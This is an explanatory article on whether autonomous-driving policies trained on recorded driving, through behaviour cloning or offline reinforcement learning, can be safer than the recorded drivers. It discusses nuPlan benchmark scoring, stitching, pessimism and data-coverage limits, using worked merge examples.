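# Can a driving policy learned from recorded driving be safer than the driving it learned from?

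## Recorded driving, learned policies, and what "safer than the data" can mean

A driving policy is the rule an automated car uses to decide what to do next from what it perceives. In most current research the rule is a neural network, which engineers fit to a logged dataset, a fixed record of what a car sensed, what it did, and what the road users around it did. The demonstrator is the person or system whose driving was recorded. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) describes one public dataset, nuPlan, which contains 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Human operators drove all of it manually and were instructed to drive naturally and safely. Most comparable datasets also include some automated driving, and a policy that copies them may copy the automation's faults.

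Whether a policy trained on recorded driving can be safer than the people it learned from depends on how training uses the recordings and, less obviously, on which driver the policy is compared with.

### Copying the driver

The simplest use of a log is behaviour cloning, which means training the policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded situation. Write $s_i$ for the situation at moment $i$, $a_i$ for what the demonstrator did, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with network weights $\theta$. Training then looks for

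$$\min_\theta \sum_i d\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big),$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two actions lie. Nothing in this formula refers to safety. An action that led to a near miss counts exactly as much as one that avoided it.

A clone can fit its data closely and still drive badly. Suppose that on a straight road, at 15 metres per second, it holds a heading half a degree to the right of the recorded one. The car drifts sideways by 13 centimetres a second, so after four seconds it is half a metre from the recorded path and still pointing at the kerb. The log holds few examples of a car in that position, because the recorded drivers corrected their drift much earlier. The network therefore has to extrapolate, and its next error is likely to be larger and carry the car further out. This growth in error is called compounding error, and the difference between the situations in the data and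 those the policy's own driving produces is called distribution shift.

Suppose a clone makes $T = 150$ decisions in a drive (15 seconds at ten a second) and, while on familiar ground, has a chance of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ of getting each one wrong. If the car recovered after every mistake, the expected number of mistakes would be $\varepsilon T = 0.15$. If instead one mistake put the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later decision was wrong too, the expected number could reach $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, or about 11. Real clones fall somewhere between these extremes, but the second expression grows with the square of the length of the drive, so a low error rate on recorded situations gives little assurance that the clone will make few mistakes over a whole drive.

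*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) shows a nuPlan case involving PDM-Open, a small planner cloned from human driving. PDM-Open forecasts the human's path well, but half a second into the simulation it is already extrapolating its own errors, and it eventually drives off the road.

A test can catch this only if the policy controls the car. In open-loop testing, the car follows its recorded path whatever the policy proposes, and the tester compares the proposal with what the human did, so errors can't accumulate. In closed-loop testing, the policy drives, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested a cloned planner called UrbanDriver both ways. It scored 0.90 out of 1 in open loop but 0.68 in closed loop, even though its training had included artificially disturbed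 examples, a standard remedy for drift. A hand-written rule that follows the lane centre and keeps its distance from the car ahead scored 0.30 in open loop and 0.73 in closed loop. Matching the human moment by moment is evidently a different skill from driving safely.

### Learning from consequences

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out the main alternative to cloning. In reinforcement learning the designer writes down a reward $r(s, a)$, for instance a large penalty for a collision and a small credit for progress, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

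$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinarily the search proceeds by trial and error. The current policy acts, training uses the result to improve it, and the improved policy acts again. On a public road this would mean learning about collisions by having them.

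Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) trains a policy on a fixed dataset, without trials. The dataset records the actions of a demonstrator, whose rule for choosing them is called the behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$. The learned policy first drives after training ends.

A reward lets training favour one recorded action over another in the same situation. Training fits a critic, a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the future reward if the car takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows the policy afterwards. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimates. It can also learn to join parts of different recorded trajectories into a sequence that no demonstrator drove, which is called stitching. This is the main reason to think that a policy might outdo its data without any new driving.

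The obstacle is again distribution shift, this time in the critic. The function $Q$ gives an estimate for any action, including actions that no driver in the log took in that situation, and the log contains no outcomes to correct those estimates. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick actions whose estimates are too high. The quality of the learned policy therefore depends heavily on support, the situations and actions that appear in the dataset often enough to estimate their consequences, and on pessimism, which means lowering estimates in proportion to how poorly the data supports them.

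### Three degrees of "offline"

Researchers apply the words "learned from logs" to procedures that add very different amounts to the logs.

- **Fixed data only.** Training sees the recorded situations, the recorded actions and what followed. Cloning and offline RL in the strict sense of Levine and colleagues both belong here.
- **Computed scores for undriven trajectories.** A program takes a recorded scene, lays candidate trajectories into it that nobody drove, and calculates for each whether the car would have left the road or overlapped the recorded path of another vehicle. The NAVSIM benchmark works with scores of this kind. The calculation contributes geometry and traffic rules that the log itself does not contain, and it usually assumes that everyone else would have moved as they did.
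- **New rollouts in a simulator built from logs.** A rollout is a stretch of driving produced by running the policy step by step. The simulator places the car in a recorded scene and lets the policy take over, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion or follow some model of traffic. The log supplies the street and the opening positions, and the experience from then on is new.

The more a training procedure adds to the recorded driving, the easier it is for the policy to surpass the drivers it learned from, and the more the result depends on what was added. A policy that crashed many thousands of times in simulation has information about crashes that no human log could have given it. How far that information can be trusted depends on whether the simulated traffic behaved like real traffic.

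### Safer than whom?

"Safer than the data" is also ambiguous. A learned policy can be compared with at least four drivers or stand-ins for drivers, given here roughly in order of difficulty.

1. *Safer than a clone of the same data.* This is the usual experiment in papers on offline RL, and the least demanding, because clones tend to drive worse than the people they copy. In *CaRL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for driving, cloned planners reach 85 to 90 points out of 100 on nuPlan's non-reactive test, while the recorded human reaches 93.5. A new policy could beat all of these clones and still be less safe than the human.
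2. *Safer than the average demonstrator.* People lapse at different moments. A policy that reproduces what most of them do most of the time, or that gives more weight to the careful ones, could come out ahead of the average without ever doing anything new.
3. *Safer than the best demonstrator in the same situation.* Copying the best person is no longer enough. The policy has to find an action, or a stitched sequence, that nobody in the log chose at that spot. The log then holds no outcome for it, and the claim that it is safer rests on a critic, a computed score or a simulator.
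4. *Safe in situations no demonstrator entered.* The reference driver has gone. One can only ask whether the car got through, and support in the data is missing by definition.

The order reflects only difficulty. A policy might recover well from an unusual position and still drive worse on ordinary streets than the average driver in the log.

Most driving benchmarks can directly compare a policy only with the average demonstrator. Each scene records how one person drove, so there is no way to pick the best of several drivers in the same situation. A policy with a higher mean score than the humans across a thousand scenes may still have scored lower than the human in several hundred of them.

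### The nuPlan test and its ceiling

nuPlan is a simulator and benchmark as well as a dataset, and researchers have settled on it as the common place to compare a policy with the human whose driving it started from. The simulator sets up a recorded scene, hands the car to the policy for 15 seconds, and computes a score from 0 to 100. The policy outputs a planned trajectory. A standard tracking controller (a linear quadratic regulator, or LQR) turns the plan into steering and acceleration, and a simple model of vehicle motion moves the car.

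There are two versions of closed-loop traffic. In the non-reactive version all other road users repeat their recorded motion regardless of what the test car does. In the reactive version the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from traffic physics that sets a car's acceleration at

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left(1 - \Big(\frac{v}{v_0}\Big)^{\delta} - \Big(\frac{s^*}{s}\Big)^2\right),$$

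with $v$ the speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ the gap the car ought to keep, $a$ its maximum acceleration and $\delta$ a constant. An IDM car speeds up towards its target unless the gap is short, and it sticks to the centre of its lane. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded motion in both versions.

Dauner and colleagues give the scoring rules in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). Four sub-scores act as multipliers, so that a failure in one of them can reduce the whole scene to zero. Four others go into a weighted average:

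$$\text{score} = \prod_{m} \text{score}_m \times \frac{\sum_w \text{weight}_w \cdot \text{score}_w}{\sum_w \text{weight}_w}.$$

They also report a score for the human driver, using log replay, which feeds the recorded trajectory to the controller as if a planner had proposed it. The scenes come from Val14, a set of 1,118 covering 14 types of situation, and the traffic is non-reactive.

| Sub-score | Role | Replayed human |
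|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | multiplier | 99 |
| Stays on drivable surface | multiplier | 98 |
| Keeps out of oncoming traffic | multiplier | 99 |
| Makes at least 20% of the human's progress | multiplier | 100 |
| Time to collision stays above 0.95 seconds | weight 5 | 94 |
| Progress, as a share of the human's | weight 5 | 99 |
| Speed limit | weight 4 | 97 |
| Comfort | weight 2 | 99 |

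Time to collision is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion.

The top row shows why a gain in safety is hard to demonstrate. Human logs contain almost no collisions. All of Val14 is less than five hours of driving, and an ordinary person rarely crashes in five hours. The human's collision score is 99, so a policy can improve on it by at most one point. On NAVSIM the human scores 100, so a policy can't improve on it.

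Putting the averages from the table into the formula gives the human a score of about 93.1 (the published score differs slightly because the multiplication is done scene by scene). A policy that matched the human in every other respect but never had an at-fault collision would score about 94.0, so the missing point is worth about 0.9 points. Never breaking the speed limit would instead add about 0.7 points. Dauner and colleagues note that the recorded drivers often exceed the limit. When a policy scores a point or two above the human on nuPlan, the total therefore doesn't show whether it avoided crashes, kept to the limit or kept more distance. Readers need the sub-scores to see that, and the collision sub-score will have barely changed.

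The same scarcity affects training. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *TreeIRL*, a paper from the robotaxi company Motional, that safety-critical events such as aggressive cut-ins and jaywalkers are rare on the road and equally rare in the data. A collision penalty has little effect on training when the log contains no collisions.

### How the replayed human loses points

Researchers also use two other sets of nuPlan scenes, Test14-random (261 scenes) and Test14-hard (272, weighted towards unusual situations). *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reported log-replay scores for both, and *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, lists those scores alongside the Val14 scores. The table adds two rule-based planners: IDM, here driving the test car, and PDM-Closed, by Dauner and colleagues.

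| | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, non-reactive | Test14-hard, reactive | Test14-random, non-reactive | Test14-random, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay (human) | 93.53 | 80.32 | 85.96 | 68.80 | 94.03 | 75.86 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.12 | 65.08 | 75.19 | 90.05 | 91.63 |
| IDM | 75.60 | 77.33 | 56.15 | 62.26 | 70.39 | 74.42 |

A human who drove through a scene without incident can still score below 100. In non-reactive traffic, this is partly because of the controller. Dauner and colleagues found that it occasionally drifts from the trajectory it is supposed to track, so the replayed car is not quite where the human was. The remaining lost points come from things the human actually did, such as speeding or following closely. Even so, the non-reactive score is a fairly demanding reference, because the human's path and everyone else's recorded motion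 come from the same 15 seconds and fit together.

The recorded motions of other cars stop fitting as soon as the policy does something different from the human driver. Suppose the human drove at 10 metres per second with another car 12 metres behind, and the policy prefers 8. The follower still moves at its recorded 10, so the gap closes by 2 metres every second. After six seconds the follower hits the back of the test car, which an attentive driver would be very unlikely to do. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021), the paper that first proposed the benchmark, cites earlier work in which most failures in closed-loop simulation had this kind of cause. If the policy instead drives faster than the human did, objects that the recording car had not yet seen can appear abruptly in front of the test car.

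nuPlan's scoring rules deal with part of this. The collision sub-score counts only collisions in which the test car is at fault: hitting something stationary, hitting something with its front, or a side collision while it is in an intersection or across several lanes. A car that takes a hit from behind is not at fault, and the time-to-collision check leaves out vehicles behind as well. Slowness still costs points through the progress score, which is a ratio to the human's progress. Driving at 80% of the human's pace takes about six points off the weighted average, several times what a policy could gain by eliminating every at-fault collision. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) makes the general objection that any part of a score tied to the human log counts against planners that diverge from it, however well they drive.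 For a policy whose extra safety consists in extra caution, that is an awkward yardstick.

Non-reactive traffic can also distort training. According to Tomov and colleagues, policies trained among replayed cars may become too cautious about rear collisions, while training among simple reactive cars may teach them no caution about such collisions.

Reactive traffic largely solves the problem of the car behind, but it makes log replay unreliable as a reference. The IDM vehicles leave their recorded paths within seconds, while the replayed human keeps to the recorded path and cannot respond. If the car ahead changed lanes in reality but its IDM version stays in its lane, the replayed car hits it from behind and is at fault, whereas a real driver would have braked. In *CaRL*, the human's Val14 score falls from 93.5 with non-reactive traffic to 80.3 with reactive traffic, and a sub-score that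 is almost certainly for collisions falls from 98.8 to 85.6. Because that sub-score is a multiplier, its fall alone would lower the total to about 81, which accounts for nearly all of the loss.

PDM-Closed, a planner with no learned parts, shows that 80.32 is a low bar. At each step it builds 15 candidate trajectories along the centre of the lane, from five target speeds and three sideways positions, with IDM controlling the distance to the car ahead. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps their present velocity, then scores them with a close copy of nuPlan's metric and picks the best. If even the best would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard. It never changes lanes. It scores 92.12 on reactive Val14, almost 12 points above the replayed human, and also beats log replay on the other two reactive tests, but it scores below log replay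 on all three non-reactive tests. It benefits from scoring candidates much as the benchmark does, and from surrounding traffic that runs on the same car-following model as its proposals.

A policy trained purely by imitation can also outscore the replayed human. The planner in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* scores 80.59 on reactive Test14-random, where the human scores 75.86. The ranking reverses on the non-reactive version of the same scenes, where the planner scores 86.48 and the human 94.03, so the reactive result alone doesn't show that the planner is the better driver.

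The ranking of planners also depends on the traffic model. It shifts, most clearly on Test14-hard, when *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM vehicles with a learned model of how drivers react. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* summarizes the result as showing that learned planners look comparatively better in more realistic traffic. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) finds that when the test car departs from its log, learned traffic models avoid many of the collisions that replayed traffic produces, but still collide markedly more often than when the car follows the log. A policy that aims to be safer than the human will depart from the log by design, so it will be tested where the simulation is least reliable.

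## A worked example: two recorded drivers at a merge and a safer third course

Benchmark scores combine thousands of decisions, so they don't show where a gain in safety comes from. An invented case with two decisions and known risks is easier to follow.

A car is on a motorway when a lorry merges ahead of it. The log holds many recordings of this moment, half from driver A and half from driver B. Driver A eases off early, which carries no risk, and arrives at a medium gap behind the lorry. A then closes up, and this ends in a crash with probability 0.020. Driver B keeps speed and then brakes hard, with a crash probability of 0.010. If the braking succeeds, B arrives at the same medium gap and holds it, with a crash probability of 0.001. (Real merges are far safer than this. The large numbers keep the arithmetic readable.)

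Driver A's total risk is 0.020. Driver B's is $0.010 + 0.990 \times 0.001$, or about 0.011.

In each situation of this log, each of the two actions makes up half of the examples. A behaviour clone therefore chooses 50:50 at the merge and 50:50 again at the medium gap, whatever it did before. That produces four courses in roughly equal shares:

| At the merge | At the medium gap | Who drove it | Crash risk |
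|---|---|---|---|
| Ease off early | Close up | Driver A | 0.020 |
| Brake late | Hold | Driver B | 0.011 |
| Ease off early | Hold | Nobody | 0.001 |
| Brake late | Close up | Nobody | 0.030 |

The clone's average risk is about 0.015, the same as the two drivers' average. It takes the safest course in a quarter of its drives, but only by chance, and it takes the most dangerous one just as often. An engineer who noticed that B has the better record could clone B alone, for an average risk of 0.011.

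### Working backwards from the last step

Offline RL can find the 0.001 course deliberately. Let the reward be −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The critic's value for an action is then minus the probability of a crash, and it is simpler to drop the minus sign and write $R(s,a)$ for the risk of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and making the safest choices afterwards. If $c(s,a)$ is the risk of the step itself and $s'$ the situation it leads to,

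$$R(s,a) = c(s,a) + \big(1 - c(s,a)\big)\,\min_{a'} R(s',a').$$

This is a special case of the Bellman equation, which Levine and colleagues give in its general form. Training solves it backwards from the end of the drive.

The medium gap is the last step, so the only risk there is that of the action taken, which is 0.020 for closing up and 0.001 for holding. Holding is safer, so the risk from the medium gap onward is 0.001. At the merge, easing off has a total risk of $0 + 1 \times 0.001 = 0.001$, and late braking has a total risk of $0.010 + 0.990 \times 0.001 = 0.011$. The policy therefore eases off and then holds, combining A's first step with B's second. Although both steps come from the recordings, the policy is safer than either driver in the same situation, with a twentieth of A's risk and an eleventh of B's.

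The minimum in the equation makes the stitching possible. If the calculation instead used whatever the recorded driver did next, the policy would brake late. The recorded driver always closed up after easing off, so easing off would get a risk of 0.020, while late braking would get 0.011. Any method that rates an action by how complete recorded drives turned out has this weakness, including the well-known Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns to continue recorded sequences to reach a requested total reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching its central limitation, because the model may not reliably produce a desired combination that no recorded sequence contains in full. *DaCe-DT* (2026) illustrates the problem with the same pattern as the merge, using one trajectory that starts well and fails later and another that starts badly and ends well.

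Stitching also needs much less data than judging whole drives. A drive with ten two-way choices in a row has 1,024 possible courses. Judging them only by complete recordings requires recordings of every course, while a critic needs enough examples of each of the 20 options. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that the many possible sequences pass through the same situations, so one estimate per situation and action serves all of them. Methods that ignore this, such as reweighting entire recorded trajectories, can need exponentially more data as the number of decisions grows.

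Evidence that this happens outside toy examples comes partly from other fields. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained an offline RL policy to schedule jobs from datasets that included randomly generated schedules, and the policy improved on the individual schedules in its data. The paper describes this result as consistent with stitching and notes that broader datasets offer more alternative continuations to combine. That is a slight problem for driving, where companies instruct their operators to drive carefully and much alike. If A and B had both eased off and closed up, their recordings would have offered no alternative continuations to combine.

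### Whether the two medium gaps are the same

The calculation treated the medium gap after easing off as the same situation as the medium gap after hard braking. No driver in the log eased off and then held, so the figure of 0.001 comes entirely from B's drives.

Suppose the log leaves out the traffic behind. When A eases off early, the car behind comes up close, which makes A close up on the lorry. When B brakes hard, the car behind drops back. Holding the gap is safe for B, but with a tailgater it might carry a risk of 0.030 for A. The critic still assigns holding a risk of 0.001. The stitched policy eases off, holds the gap and crashes in 3% of its drives, more often than either driver, and this risk could not have been detected from the log.

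The car behind is a hidden confounder, meaning something missing from the record that affects both what the driver did and how it turned out. The theory of offline RL usually rules out hidden confounders by assumption. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) require the dataset to be "compliant", meaning that what follows a recorded step depends on the past only through the recorded situation and action. As long as that holds, the drivers may choose their actions in any way, even perversely. The assumption fails if A reacted to a car in the mirror that the log did not capture.

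Adding more of B's drives would only make the wrong figure look more certain. A fuller description of the situation would remove the false match. If the description includes the previous five seconds of driving, the medium gap after easing off and the medium gap after braking become different situations. But this also prevents stitching, since nobody in the log held the gap after easing off. In practice, a neural network distinguishes situations implicitly, by representing some as similar and others as different. As *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* notes, trajectories can be joined wherever the network's encoder maps their situations to similar representations, and designers have limited control over which ones those are.

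### Averaging out separate mistakes

Imitation alone can also outdo the people it imitates, with no reward and no critic, if their mistakes differ.

Take three drivers, each of whom mishandles 10% of situations in the same wrong way, and suppose that which situations those are is independent from driver to driver. A policy that does what at least two of the three would do goes wrong only where two or more of them do:

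$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

It errs in 2.8% of situations, against 10% for each driver.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model trained purely to imitate can beat every expert in its data. A model that fits the data perfectly chooses each action as often as the experts did, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best expert's. It can beat them all only when it favours the most common choice instead. Engineers control this with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the model keeps the experts' proportions, and near 0 it almost always takes the most likely action, which amounts to a majority vote.

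The paper also proves that a clone can outperform the expert it learned from even when there is only one. If a single driver knows the right action but slips at random 10% of the time, the right action is still the most common one in every kind of situation, so a low-temperature clone makes none of the slips.

In the experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict the next move in human chess games from Lichess, and capped the rating of the players each model could learn from. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. The researchers attribute this to stronger players varying less, which leaves less to average out. Their measurements of how varied the moves were in common positions fit that explanation.

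Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average. The gain came mostly from large improvements in a small share of positions, where a weak player might blunder. Driving may be similar, because a small error does little harm at most moments.

A majority vote does not correct mistakes that people share. If all three drivers mishandle the same 10% of situations, so does the policy. If half of each driver's bad situations are common to all three and the rest are independent, the error falls only to 5.8%. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with some of the same authors, notes that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are usually correlated. The paper's own test used artificial experts whose errors were independent by construction, and a model trained on 100 experts who each knew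 20% of the facts answered over 80% of questions correctly. Drivers' errors are not independent in this way, since many drivers speed on the same roads and follow too closely in the same traffic.

Abreu and colleagues also describe a way around shared errors, which they call skill selection. The imitator can still outperform the experts if each expert contributes more of the data on situations they handle well. For example, the drivers who cope well with snow might have recorded most of the driving in snow.

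The word "averaging" can also mislead, because the result depends on what the training procedure averages. Suppose an obstacle lies in the lane, and half the recorded drivers pass 1.5 metres to its left and half 1.5 metres to its right. A clone trained to output a single steering value that minimises the squared distance to the recorded values will output their mean, which steers straight into the obstacle. A vote avoids this, but only if the network can assign separate probabilities to left and right.

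A vote would not have found the safe course at the merge. The two drivers' habits are equally common there, so there is no majority. If A had supplied 60% of the recordings, the most common action at each step would have been A's, and a low-temperature clone would have had a risk of 0.020. Only a reward can identify holding the gap as the safer choice, because a vote selects only the most common action. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their results give no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not devise.

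### Actions that nobody recorded

So far the policy has only chosen among actions in the log, but nothing in the equation above restricts the minimum to those.

Suppose that at the medium gap there are ten further actions that no driver took, such as swerving onto the hard shoulder or accelerating past the lorry. Each has a true crash risk of 0.05. The critic has never seen their outcomes, so its estimates are off by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.04. The estimates are right on average, but the policy doesn't use the average. It looks for the lowest. The lowest of ten independent normal errors lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the expected lowest estimate is

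$$0.05 - 1.54 \times 0.04 \approx -0.012.$$

A crash risk cannot be negative, but a network with an unrestricted output can produce a negative estimate. The estimate of −0.012 is also below the 0.001 for holding the gap. With these numbers, at least one of the ten estimates falls below 0.001 in about 69% of cases, and the policy then takes an action that is 50 times as dangerous as the stitched course. Working backwards spreads the error, because the false −0.012 also becomes the estimated risk of arriving at the medium gap and then enters the estimates for the merge.

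Jin and colleagues show the same effect in a simple case, a single choice among several actions, some recorded more often than others. An action recorded only once may have the highest average reward by luck, and a policy that picks the highest average will choose it. They call this spurious correlation because the choice of action and the error in its estimated reward come from the same data.

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means adding a penalty to the estimated risk of each unrecorded action. A penalty of two standard deviations adds 0.08. This raises the expected lowest estimate among those actions from −0.012 to 0.068, well above the estimate for holding the gap. If the estimate for holding the gap is exact, the policy now chooses an unrecorded action in only about 0.6% of cases.

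Stitching survives this, because both halves of the stitched course are in the log many times and attract almost no penalty. The guarantee behind it takes one line. Jiang and Xie derive it for rewards; for risks it reads as follows. Let $U(a)$ be an upper bound on the true risk of action $a$, and let $\hat a$ be the action with the lowest upper bound. Then for any other action $b$,

$$\text{risk}(\hat a) \;\le\; U(\hat a) \;\le\; U(b) \;=\; \text{risk}(b) + \big(U(b) - \text{risk}(b)\big).$$

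The chosen action can be worse than $b$ by at most the slack in the bound for $b$. Errors about other actions, however large, don't widen this gap as long as the bounds hold. Jiang and Xie extend this to whole policies, showing that a pessimistic learner can do nearly as well as any policy whose situations and actions the data cover well. Jin and colleagues prove a similar result for sequences of decisions. They show that the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the uncertainty summed along the best policy's path. If the penalties on the two steps of the stitched course were 0.0005 each, and the stitched course were the best available, the learned policy could be at most 0.002 riskier than that course.

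The proviso about the bounds is hard to satisfy, partly because a car can choose among a continuum of steering angles and accelerations. With 1,000 independent candidates instead of ten, the expected lowest estimate drops to about −0.080. Adding the penalty of 0.08 brings it to roughly zero, which is again below the risk of holding the gap. A penalty large enough for a few actions can therefore fail for many, which is why Jin and colleagues ask for a bound that holds for all situations and actions at once. In a real network, the errors for neighbouring actions are similar, so the effective number of candidates is smaller. Someone must also estimate the size of the errors, because networks don't come with a reliable measure of them. If a designer took the standard deviation to be 0.01 when it was really 0.04, one of the ten unrecorded actions would still have the lowest estimate after the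 penalty about 35% of the time.

Pessimism also has a drawback. If one of the ten actions were really the safest of all, with a risk of 0.0001, the penalty would almost always exclude it as well.

### Why crash counts can't supply the risks

The example simply stated that holding the gap has a risk of 0.001. Learning that figure from recorded crashes would take an enormous log. If the risk on each pass is $p$, the probability of $n$ passes without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is no more than 0.001, one needs an unbroken run so long that it would happen at most 5% of the time if the risk were that high:

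$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000.$$

That is 3,000 crash-free passes for one action in one situation. A single crash among them raises the requirement to more than 4,700. nuPlan's 1,282 hours would supply only 1,282 such passes even if every hour contained one lorry merging ahead and every driver then held a medium gap. Real risks are also much lower than the invented ones. For a risk of one in a million, the same formula gives three million passes.

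Actions can easily be ranked wrongly when the log is smaller. A log with 100 recordings of B's hard braking, which has a risk of 0.010, has a 37% chance of containing no crashes. Late braking would then look as safe as easing off.

Designers therefore build rewards from proxies that vary on every drive, even when nobody crashes. A common one is time to collision. A car 20 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Each time B brakes late, this value gets low, and a critic can learn from a few dozen examples that braking late is worse than easing off.

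But a proxy can also fail to measure a danger. Suppose A closes up on the lorry at 1 metre a second, from 25 metres to 8. The time to collision never falls below 8 seconds, and it becomes infinite once A matches the lorry's speed. A reward that penalised only short times to collision would be as high for closing up as for holding the gap, so it would not train the policy to choose the safer one. But at 25 metres a second, a gap of 8 metres leaves about a third of a second to react if the lorry brakes. The designer has to add a separate penalty for following too closely to account for that. A policy trained this way is safer by the chosen measures, but a claim that it crashes less needs further evidence.

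### When offline RL beats a clone

The merge example was built to favour offline RL. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) examines when the advantage holds more generally, including whether it does when the recorded driver was already good.

Their analysis depends on a number $C^*$, which measures how well the data cover the best possible policy. It is the largest factor by which the best policy uses any action in any situation more often than the data do. If the best policy generated the data, $C^* = 1$. At the merge it is about 2, because each of the two good actions makes up only half of the recorded choices in its situation. Let $N$ be the number of recorded steps, $|S|$ the number of distinct situations and $H$ the effective length of the task in decisions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the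 expected shortfall from the best policy is at most

$$\text{clone: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}, \qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}.$$

The first term for the clone does not contain $N$, so a clone keeps the faults of the recorded drivers however large the log grows, whereas both terms for offline RL shrink towards zero.

With flawless data the order reverses, and the clone has the lower bound. Suppose $|S|H/N$ is 0.01 and $H$ is 150. For $C^* = 1$ the clone's bound is 0.01 and offline RL's is 0.11. For $C^* = 1.01$ the clone's bound rises to 0.76, while offline RL's hardly changes. These are worst-case limits, not forecasts, so only the pattern matters. Kumar and colleagues also prove that with $C^*$ exactly 1 and no further assumptions, no method can improve on cloning by more than logarithmic factors. All the remaining error then comes from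 situations missing from the data, and a reward doesn't help with those.

They identify two conditions under which offline RL can win even with expert or nearly expert data.

A method that uses rewards has an advantage over cloning when few situations are critical, meaning that only a few actions are good enough in them. The paper's example is a robot crossing open rooms, where almost any heading will do, joined by a narrow passage that allows only one. In the rooms, the method that uses rewards quickly learns which actions are good enough, whereas a clone reproduces its demonstrator's choices, including the occasional bad one. This advantage disappears on a cliff edge, where every wrong step is fatal. Most motorway driving seems closer to the open rooms, and merges to the passage, though nobody has measured this in the paper's terms.

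The formal result requires that critical situations make up no more than about $1/H$ of the time, or one decision per drive, under any policy. Situations must appear in the data as often as they would under the best policy. In non-critical situations, there must be many good actions, and they must be clearly better than the bad ones. The log must contain *every* action in *every* situation at least some minimum number of times. No driving log comes close to this, because drivers avoid actions such as steering at the barrier. The proof also covers only one algorithm, and it assumes a finite list of situations rather than a neural network's representation of the road.

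If the policy starts from different situations than the drivers did, $C^*$ exceeds 1 even when every recorded action was perfect. The paper lists self-driving as a field where this occurs. For example, Driver B's recordings might show excellent merges entered at 25 metres a second but include few entered at 30.

The experiments used mazes, robot arms and Atari games. In one medium-sized maze with expert data, a cloned policy succeeded in 53% of attempts and a tuned version of conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic method, succeeded in 56%, a difference within the margin of error. When the expert data came from more varied starting points, the clone succeeded in 55% and the tuned method in 67%. Without the tuning, which used only recorded data, the pessimistic method succeeded in 19%. The untuned method was often no better than cloning and sometimes much worse, so the advantage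 depends on tuning as well as on the conditions in the theory.

The largest differences came from imperfect data. On one robot task, a clone of expert demonstrations succeeded in 14.5% of attempts, while the pessimistic method, given an equal amount of data that included failed attempts, succeeded in 85.7%. A critic can learn from failures what to avoid and sometimes how to recover, but human driving logs contain few failures.

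Kumar and colleagues also tested a halfway method, which estimates the value of each action assuming the demonstrator then carries on as recorded, and improves the policy once. On Atari games with imperfect data, it did significantly worse than full offline RL. At the merge, the version that follows each recorded drive to its end would prefer late braking, as shown above, and stay at 0.011. All these comparisons are with clones and measure task success, so they don't establish that offline RL drives more safely than a person.

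### What no method can guarantee without support

A driver at the merge could also change lanes to let the lorry in, but no recorded driver did. Suppose two worlds are identical except that the lane change has no risk in one and a risk of 0.5 in the other, because of fast traffic that the log doesn't show. Both worlds produce the same log, since no driver changed lanes in either, so any training method must produce the same policy in both.

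If this policy changes lanes with probability $q$ and otherwise follows the stitched course, its excess risk over the best choice is $0.001(1-q)$ in the world where changing lanes is safe and $0.499q$ in the other. Raising $q$ lowers the first and raises the second, and the larger of the two is smallest at $q = 0.002$, which means almost never changing lanes. A policy that never takes this unrecorded action has an excess risk of at most 0.001, compared with up to 0.499 for one that always takes it.

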